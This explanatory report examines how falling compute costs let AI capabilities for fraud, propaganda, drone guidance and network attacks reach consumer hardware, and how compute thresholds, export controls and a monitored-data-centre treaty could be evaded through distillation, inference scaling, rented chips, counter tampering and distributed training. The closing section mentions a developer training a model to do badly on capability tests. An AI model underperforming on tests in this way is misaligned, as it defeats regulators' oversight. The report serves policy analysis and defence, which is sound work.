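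On whole network attacks, a model that fits on one gaming graphics card probably trails the best models by more than the seven months AISI reported, because such models are about a year behind in ordinary use and do worse on long tasks.

### Fraud and persuasion

Fraud and propaganda need much less hardware. Puri estimated the computing needed for four kinds of campaign, based on real cases: a network of fake Twitter accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum, an email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, phone scams with cloned voices, and the mass production of fake nude images.

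Puri first measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, needed to generate text, images and speech. Puri then simulated each campaign, varying the number and length of the messages and the size of the language model, from 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. Puri widened the ranges of computing needs tenfold at each end, to allow for overlooked work and more efficient software. A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a chip for high-end desktop computers, could handle a large part of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would have more than enough capacity for the top of every range.

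A rough calculation for a gaming card gives a similar answer. Puri's largest version of the Brexit campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each:

100,000 × 100 ÷ 67 tokens a second ≈ 41 hours

The actual network took two weeks to post about 65,000 tweets. Generating the text of a 30-token spoken reply would take less than half a second, which leaves some time for recognising and producing speech before the person on the phone notices a pause.

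The simulation covers little besides the computing an attacker would need. In the email case, the attacker already controls company accounts, and the Brexit network had 13,000 Twitter accounts to post from. Posting as much as that network did doesn't guarantee the same influence. Above all, Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these tasks, and concedes that nobody has fully proved this.

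*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the assumption. Puri reports that it found open models with as few as 7 billion parameters to be more persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so an ordinary laptop can run it. Models that generate fake faces and voices can be even smaller. Puri cites experiments in which people recognised fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. The success rate was similar for synthetic speech, some of which came from models with fewer than 10 million parameters.

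Puri's evidence on phishing is weaker. Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and Puri notes that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on a chatbot ranking. But small models can match a larger one on one test and fall well short on another, so someone would have to test the small models' phishing emails directly. The persuasion study also used single messages. A fraud that lasts for weeks requires a model to keep track of earlier messages and adapt to the victim, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be much worse at that.

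### Drones, fake images and biology models

Some harms don't require a language model. In the war in Ukraine, armed drones have used onboard software to recognise a target and keep flying towards it after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. A person typically picks the target, and the software flies the last stretch, much as the liquid networks flew a drone to a red chair.

The computation is modest. An object detector that Puri uses to estimate the workload of a self-driving car needs 80 billion FLOP per image. At 30 images a second, that is

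80 billion × 30 = 2.4e12 FLOP/s

or 3% of what an RTX 4090 can do. Large numbers of drones would make such weapons more dangerous, as Puri notes of automated swarms, but each drone can carry its own small computer.

DeepNude, a 2019 app, used a lightweight image model to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. Copies kept circulating after the original code came down, and Puri links them to a wave of sexual extortion.

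Specialised biology models are harder to judge. They learn from data such as protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they are valuable in medicine. Running them can take little compute. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP, or between 20 minutes and a little over three hours of arithmetic on an RTX 4090. A small model trained on sensitive data could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on harmless data, so parameter count is a poor guide to the risk. The user would also need materials, a laboratory and the skill to work in it, none of which a model supplies.

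### Which harms need the largest models

The other harms fall into a rough order, based on the smallest systems that researchers have tested or people have used. Smaller systems may turn out to be enough.

| Harm | System in the evidence | Work without human help | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to a chosen target | Object detector | Seconds to minutes | Small onboard computer |
| Fake faces and voices | 10 million to 1 billion parameters | One image or recording | Laptop |
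| Persuasive political messages | 7 billion parameters | One message | Laptop |
| Spotting simple flaws in software | 20 billion parameters, with many false alarms | About a minute per file | One gaming card |
| Building exploits from known flaws | GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash | Hours | Probably a server |
| Attacking a whole network | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which stalled partway | About 20 hours for a human expert | Server |

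The longer tasks in this list mostly involve larger models. A mistake in one message doesn't spoil the next, but breaking into a network requires building each step on the last, reading a lot of unfamiliar material and recovering from errors. Heavy compression also tends to harm performance most on long inputs and long chains of tool use. So although a gaming card can already run the models behind most of the fraud and propaganda in the table, the ability to take over a whole network will probably be among the last capabilities to reach that hardware.

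## Whether leaders and defenders stay ahead as capability spreads

By the time a capability reaches gaming graphics cards, the company that first trained a model with it usually has stronger models, and everyone else has had some months of warning. People disagree about how long such leads last and whether a lead held by a few companies protects anyone else.

### Three developers and a dangerous ability

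Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, reduce the spread of capabilities to one formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(money))

Here f_h gives the amount of computation that a sum of money buys, which grows as chips get cheaper, and f_a gives the performance that this computation yields, which grows as methods improve. The cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. This fall in cost is the access effect. Spending $1,000 in 2021 also produced a better program than it did in 2017, and this improvement is the performance effect.

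One illustration has three developers, each spending a fixed amount on training: a large company trying to advance the frontier, a smaller company with a substantial budget, and an individual with very little money. Suppose a model gains dangerous ability X once its performance passes a certain level. At first, none of them can afford to train a model to that level. One round of efficiency improvements brings it within the large company's budget, a second within the smaller company's, and a third within the individual's. By then, the large company may have discovered a further dangerous ability, Y, that the other two still can't reach.

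The illustration assumes that all three get every improvement at the same time and use only models they trained themselves. Large companies keep some methods secret and have raised their spending much faster than others, so their lead can last longer than it does in the illustration. But if a company publishes the parameters of a model with ability X, anyone with enough hardware to run the model has that ability immediately. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, expects even secret parameters to eventually appear on the dark web.

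The lead also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a million times more compute than its rivals gains almost nothing from it on that task. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leaders reach it, the access effect lets everyone else catch up.

In contests such as automated trading, by contrast, a tiny advantage in speed can decide who makes the profit, and leaders may continue to dominate even if their models are only slightly better. Even when a large company and an individual have the same model, the company has an advantage because it can run many more copies.

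### A $1,000 developer against the largest companies

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that leads will shrink for general language models too. They compare a company whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start with $1,000, which they treat as a frontier budget in 2017. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit equally. The loss follows a standard scaling formula:

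loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective training compute, which counts better methods as extra FLOP. Multiplying C by ten removes 30% of whatever loss remains above 1.7, so each tenfold increase is worth less than the one before. Starting from the 1e20 FLOP that they assume $1,000 buys, the formula gives:

| Year | Company's spending | Company's loss | Meek developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
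| 2017 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2020 | $46,000 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| 2027 | $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 2037 | $110 trillion | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. By 2027 the company is spending 340,000 times as much as the meek developer for a loss that is only 0.09 lower. The spending in the last row is impossible, because $110 trillion is roughly the world's annual economic output. The company's spending growth would have to slow long before then, which would help the meek developer.

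People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective model size a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the user can eventually afford to run the largest model there is, which closes the gap.

### Whether the gap is closing

The 2025 paper's data are mixed on whether cheaper and smaller models are catching up with the best ones. On MMLU-Pro, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were quickly approaching the best models at any price. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

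The lags in months that Epoch AI and others have measured are a poor test of the argument. In the calculation above, the meek developer of 2027 has only reached the company's level of 2022, and the delay gets longer every year even as the gap in loss closes. The argument depends on whether the difference in ability shrinks, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly unfavourable. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model was 3 points behind the leader in July and 18 behind in November, partly because Artificial Analysis had added new tests. Scores converge as a test gets too easy for everyone, and a harder test can reveal the gap again.

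OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss also fit the argument poorly. Under the formula, the company's loss is falling by less than 0.01 a year by 2026, and more slowly each year. OpenAI's loss on its own code isn't directly comparable, but its decline sped up sevenfold, which is not what steeply diminishing returns would predict. If new methods caused the speedup, OpenAI has not fully shared them, whereas the calculation assumes that both developers get every improvement.

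The assumed rate of progress may also be too high for developers with small budgets. If the meek developer's methods improved only 1.9-fold a year, Patel and Han's figure for small training runs, the gap in 2027 would be 0.17 instead of 0.09. It would still close, but much later.

Gundlach and colleagues aren't sure that their argument, which is about predicting a fixed body of human text, holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, so a model can predict text well without learning to add.

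### How two models can be close and far apart

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is the amount of compute. That is extremely slow growth, because squaring C always adds the same small amount.

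Take a task with n steps in which a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single error ruins the task. The longest task it completes half the time has

n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

steps. A model with an error rate of 1% manages 69 steps, and one with an error rate of 0.1% manages 690. On a test of single steps they would score 99% and 99.9%, and most people would call them equal. Something like this may explain why GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack.

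Both descriptions are true of chess. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer is of no use to someone who only wants to beat humans, but it is still useful for beating the best chess program.

Fogelson and colleagues think many dangerous capabilities resemble the game against a human. Once a model can reliably automate a phishing campaign or guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Other capabilities, such as breaking into a network while its defenders respond, resemble the game against another program. A small developer would eventually acquire the first kind of capability but might never catch up on the second.

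### Using the time before a capability spreads

If a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm, the lead is useful mainly as advance notice. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Toner compares the problem to a world where building a bomb took less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to prepare for the capability to spread, instead of trying to stop it from ever spreading.

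Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, and evaluators can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts earlier. A company that doesn't test its model for a dangerous ability may learn of it only after release, when the buffer is already gone.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the preparations by the point at which they interrupt the harm. For an attack on a power grid, they might look like this:

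- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance through agreements between countries to prosecute attackers.
- Defence makes the attempt fail, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software first.
- Remedy limits the damage if the attack succeeds, for instance with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

Of the measures in this list, only software repair clearly benefits from the defender having a stronger model than the attacker. Backup generators work equally well against any attacker, so they remain useful even if the leaders lose their lead.

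Bernardi and colleagues don't expect all this to happen by itself. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and AI is changing faster than tobacco did. Toner also doubts adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

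### The buffer after Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, is the closest thing so far to a real trial of the idea. The search for flaws went well, but repairs did not keep up. According to Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), a website for security developers, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of fixes for 97 of them, or 6%. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that several of the volunteers and companies that maintain this software asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

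The project was less than two months old at that point, so 6% is an early figure. But AISLE's adviser Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it odd that almost nothing had been fixed and complains that Anthropic published too little detail for outsiders to check. Anthropic has since said, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repaired software to users.

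GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after four months, which is very little time to repair software. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes the industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. A flaw that took the full 90 days would have become public before GLM-5.3 arrived only if somebody had found it in the first month. GLM-5.3 could also turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received them, so publishing a fix doesn't end the danger.

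The organisations that most need time to prepare before capability spreads are often the worst at using it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that Project Glasswing's partners were among the most advanced software organisations in the world, while hospitals, water utilities and ports run old systems with few security staff. These organisations can't simply install every fix immediately. Careful administrators test updates first because a faulty one can disrupt operations, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. There used to be too few attackers to target many of these organisations, but cheap AI removes that protection.

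Ee and Kraprayoon compare wasting the time before a dangerous capability spreads to China's experience with Covid-19. Lockdowns kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

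Even a four-month lead over attackers is useful to a company that can repair its software in four weeks. Some observers, however, think defenders have already run out of time. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep dangerous AI capabilities from attackers.

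### When a stronger model doesn't help

Byrnes argues that the power of small AI systems matters even if large, responsible organisations always have stronger ones. Manufacturing a pandemic takes a certain absolute level of ability, which Byrnes puts near that of a human-level AI that can do innovative science. An attacker who has reached that level still has that ability after somebody else builds a better model.

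The better model would protect people only if its owners used it for that purpose and succeeded. Byrnes says they might not, because they may fail to coordinate, the attack may be easier than the defence, or they may not be trying. Byrnes compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Byrnes wants that research banned and notes that many intelligent people and powerful institutions could stop it, but most of them aren't working on the problem and some are making it worse.

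*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on defending against hostile AI, argues that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to obey the law. A security company can't break into a stranger's computer to remove an attacker's AI, while the attacker can use any machine it manages to hack. Defenders have lawful access to money, staff and the police, which may outweigh this disadvantage. The essay also argues that an attacker who can win decisively in one field, such as biology, can ignore strong defences in all the others.

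How much a lead helps therefore depends on the harm. Software favours defenders, because they can search their own code with the best model available and a single fix can protect millions of machines. Cryptography is similar but slower. On 5 December 2026, after telling the American government, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They plan to move their own systems to unaffected standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. As Pilz and colleagues describe, large developers made the dangerous discovery first. Their early discovery will protect other people only if they also switch before somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) mentions a report that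 the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend the research. The companies replied in their statement that stopping wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Biology looks much worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The essay on hostile AI rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker, though it calls its ratings speculative. A vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and a better model speeds up only some of that work. The most promising defences are physical. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, and governments can stockpile masks and monitor for outbreaks. These measures take years to build, but they don't depend on anyone staying ahead in AI.

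### Observations that would favour each side

The convergence argument would be stronger if cheap models closed the gap with leading models on new and private tests, and especially in the length of task they can finish. Catching up on old tests is weak evidence because scores can't go above 100%. If the gap in task length keeps growing while scores on short questions converge, leaders will keep their advantage in contests against active defenders, even if cheap models become capable of harms that need only a fixed level of skill.

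The case for adaptation buffers would be much stronger if hospitals and utilities, as well as large technology companies, installed fixes for most of the flaws found by a new frontier model before an open model could exploit them. Stable losses from cyberattacks after the release of a model like GLM-5.3 would be further evidence, provided that attackers were using it.

Byrnes's view would gain support if leading companies had the means to protect others and didn't use them, or if attacks succeeded through flaws that a frontier model had reported months earlier. Waiting for similar evidence about pandemics would be too dangerous, but governments can test the defences directly. For example, they can send DNA suppliers disguised orders for harmless sequences that stand in for dangerous ones, and count how many the suppliers fill.

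## What cheaper capability does to compute-based governance

Protecting hospitals and setting up screening for DNA orders takes years. Much AI policy therefore tries to act earlier, by regulating the few companies and data centres that can train the strongest models. Laws in Europe, California and New York single out models by how much computation was used to train them. American export rules restrict who may buy or rent advanced chips. A stricter proposal, which no country has adopted, would move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. All of these rules get weaker as capability gets cheaper, but some will stay effective much longer than others.

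### Thresholds in the law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026. A model can also qualify if tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act can therefore cover a small model, but only if someone identifies it as dangerous.

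California's threshold is ten times higher. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments.

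New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version (New York State Senate, 2025) went further than California's law by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million, and by banning large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A replacement bill (New York State Senate, 2026) keeps the threshold of 1e26 operations, but its definitions don't mention distillation and its transparency requirements contain no such ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the change also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test.

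The distillation clause would not have covered most small models anyway. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8e22 FLOP. That would take about 33,000 hours on an H100 averaging 4e14 FLOP/s and cost about $67,000 at $2 an hour.

A model that fits on a gaming card is unlikely to reach any of these thresholds. To reach the EU's, a model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on

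1e25 ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 56 trillion tokens

and to reach the American ones, on 560 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models stay even further below the line. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scores slightly below o3, uses 3 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on as many as 50 trillion tokens would take only 9e23 FLOP. California's legislators saw this coming. Among the findings at the start of SB 53 is that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

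The state thresholds may also miss some of the most capable models. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP, so they aren't frontier models under SB 53 unless the law's method of counting compute gives a higher figure. The revenue test doesn't solve this, because it only determines which companies have the heavier duties, and those duties apply to models above the threshold.

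### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, with other evidence determining what their developers must then do. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for thresholds to work well. A first filter only has to sort models roughly, so Hooker's objection doesn't rule one out by itself. But the filter is of little use if it regularly misses dangerous models, and developers now have several ways to add capability that a measure of training compute leaves out or understates.

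When the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Since then, reasoning training has made it possible to improve some skills with much less compute than pretraining would need. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. SB 53 counts this extra compute, but a 10% increase in the total doesn't reflect such a large improvement in ability.

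Distillation is a bigger loophole in compute thresholds. If a developer spends 1e26 FLOP training a teacher model and 4.8e22 training its student, the student's own training compute is about one two-thousandth of the teacher's. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes that regulators adjust for the compute that distillation saves, and make similar corrections for fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model and heavy use of inference. To do this, regulators would need to know how the developer made the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that they currently rely on figures that developers report themselves.

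Compute spent on answering a question doesn't count as training compute at all. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. If someone trained a model with 1e24 FLOP and then used 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, it would perform like a model trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 6e26 FLOP

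which is above every threshold described here. In practice, many methods stop improving long before that point, although Ord notes that developers are quickly finding ways to make use of more inference.

This loophole is of little use to someone with a gaming card. At 67 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 15 seconds, and one 10,000 times as long would take 41 hours. Ord argues that heavy inference could make open-weight models less dangerous, because anyone who downloads the weights still has to pay for the computation. Lawmakers could count inference toward the threshold, but then the same model would be above or below it depending on how somebody used it.

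### Raising the line or lowering it

A single compute threshold can't both single out frontier models and catch models with a particular dangerous ability for long. To single out the frontier, it has to rise as leading companies use more compute. To catch the dangerous ability, it has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls, by about a factor of 3 a year on a common estimate.

Most of the political pressure is to raise compute thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, when experts expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.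 California's law also tends towards a higher threshold, because each year from 2027 a state department must recommend updates that keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

Lowering the line far enough to stop fraud and propaganda would catch a lot of legitimate work. Puri compared the computing needed for the fraud, propaganda and fake-image campaigns with the needs of five ordinary workloads: recognising objects from a self-driving car, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation engine. Every ordinary workload needed more than any of the campaigns. The protein work, for example, takes up to 1e18 FLOP, with which a 30-billion-parameter model could write

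1e18 ÷ (60 billion × 100) ≈ 170,000 posts

of 100 tokens each. The largest version of the Brexit campaign had 100,000. At the lower estimate for the protein work, 1e17 FLOP, the order is reversed for a model of this size, so the margin isn't always wide. But a regulator would still have to separate a crime from a laboratory's routine work by an amount of computation that is nearly the same for both.

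Puri accepts that limits on compute can restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of drones. Such limits can't do much about a fraud that needs only a few thousand well-written messages.

### Export controls and rented chips

Export controls restrict hardware rather than models. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It loosened the policy in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. Among other conditions, the rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires checks to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

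In November 2026 the bureau introduced a rule on rented chips, because Chinese companies could use restricted hardware in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit applies to the combined TPP of linked data centres, and it can cover chips that are already installed if their use changes. The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access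 To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is 7.5e17 FLOP/s, so a year's work at 40% of full speed comes to

7.5e17 × 0.4 × 3.15e7 seconds ≈ 9.5e24 FLOP

A Chinese company could therefore stay just below the limit and still, in a year, train a model close to the EU's threshold, or train a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in 15 weeks. As methods improve, the same 750 chips will produce better models every year. A customer might also rent from several unconnected providers, which Ansari sees as a weakness of customer checks generally.

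The limit is even looser for inference. The 750 chips have 60,000 GB of memory, which would hold 75 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits, with no memory left for their caches. That is plenty for a hacking group but far too little for a company serving hundreds of millions of users.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. Puri's comparison includes recommendation engines among the harmless workloads that need a lot of compute, so the exemption is an example of how a limit on compute has to allow ordinary business.

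Export controls can still slow the spread of capability to gaming cards, because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that want far more than 750 chips. The controls have no effect on models that people have already downloaded. Puri notes that none of the MacBook chips in the study's comparison are subject to export controls. The November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control was part of a 2025 framework that the government had never enforced.

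The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

### A treaty built on monitored data centres

The strictest plan is an international agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025. As Barnett, of the same institute, describes it, countries would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP and move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would also track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. People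 could keep using existing models.

The plan concentrates on training because inference is much harder to control. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and a site of that size is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone examining the electricity supply, but the finished model can run on a few chips. Deleting a dangerous model after training wouldn't be reliable, because the weights of the top open models take up only about 1 terabyte, normal training leaves copies on many machines, and no country can prove to another that it has erased every copy. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, either by detecting forbidden work or by checking that chips ran only approved models.

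Suppose the agreement left clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 would have 1,280 GB of memory, more than enough to run DeepSeek V4 Pro. If someone published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model of that size, anyone with such a cluster could use it without an inspector finding out.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" models broadly, as those that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. The plan allows people to keep running all existing models, so it assumes that none of them qualifies. That assumption gets harder to defend with each open-weight release. GLM-5.3 already builds working exploits, and nobody can recall its weights.

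The monitoring technology is also unfinished. Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to being usable. Cloud companies already keep billing records that reveal large jobs, and software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator isn't trying to hide it. An H100 contains counters that track FLOP, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware might be able to alter the readings. Rival countries would need tamper-resistant counters to trust each other's figures, and no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that these counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread.

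Putting the counters in place would therefore take 5.5 to 8 years in total. If the compute needed to train a given capability fell threefold every year, one that takes 1e25 FLOP today would take between 2.4e22 and 1.5e21 FLOP by then. An RTX 4090 running at full speed could perform the smaller amount in less than a year. Progress in small training runs has been slower than this, so the compute needed would probably be higher, but the counters could still arrive too late for the smaller clusters.

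### Why cheap training would end the plan

Barnett rates each threat to the plan by how easily governments could reverse it. They could respond to tampering with more intrusive inspections and could try to recover chips that had spread to hidden sites, though this would be difficult. Continued algorithmic progress gets the worst rating, "almost impossible" to reverse, since governments can't take back a method that thousands of researchers have read about.

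Better methods would undermine the agreement by making training runs below the legal threshold dangerous, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. Clusters too small to monitor would also become large enough to train a dangerous model. At Barnett's end point, where one gaming card is enough, there would be no large site to inspect and no unusual purchase to trace. Governments would have to control every gaming PC, including those people had bought years earlier.

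The agreement would probably fail well before that. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s can do

16 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15e7 seconds ≈ 2e23 FLOP

in a year. Nobody knows how much computation a catastrophic ability requires. If it took 1e25 FLOP today and the cost fell threefold a year, an unmonitored cluster of this size could train it in about three and a half years, compared with seven and a half for one gaming card. Reducing the limit from 16 chips to 4 would gain only 15 months, and would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection.

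Distributed training, which splits one training run across many sites, could shorten the wait further. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them, but a skilled group might be able to disguise that traffic.

### Restricting research on efficiency

Governments could try to stop the methods from improving. Barnett thinks they would need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Ideally, the restrictions would cover only work that increases general capabilities, so people could still develop safe, narrow systems. Inspectors could keep track of researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them into a secret project without anyone noticing.

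Barnett also describes how this could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government that was following the rules might still keep inspectors out of its classified laboratories, and its rivals would have no way of knowing that it was complying. Interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Research that makes small models more efficient would also be hard to restrict. The NanoGPT speedrun showed that volunteers can do it, and they are a larger and less organized group than the people who can advance the frontier. A ban on new research would leave today's improved datasets in circulation, and preventing better ones might require regulating something as ordinary as filtering web pages.

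Such a ban would also be expensive, because research that makes AI cheaper to train or run reduces everybody's bills and electricity use. Some of this research would be hard to classify. Kim's compression method gives a model no new abilities, but it moves existing ones onto cheaper hardware, which is what a government worried about the spread of dangerous models would want to prevent. Governments would have to act before anyone had demonstrated the danger, because they couldn't withdraw the results afterwards.

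A temporary restriction seems more realistic than a permanent one. If training costs would otherwise fall threefold a year, a two-year pause in efficiency research would leave them nine times as high as they would have been. The delay could help a great deal, but only if hospitals and utilities used it to repair their software.

### Rules that don't count FLOP

A regulator could instead test what a model can do, as Article 51 already allows. Efficiency gains don't weaken this approach directly, because a model that builds exploits fails the test however little compute it took to train. But Puri warns that good tests require a lot of expertise and quickly go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. The Hugging Face leaderboard alone lists more than 5,000 models, far too many to test, so regulators would need some way to choose which to test first.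 Tests can make up for some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds but can't replace them, because training compute is one of the few measures available before a model exists.

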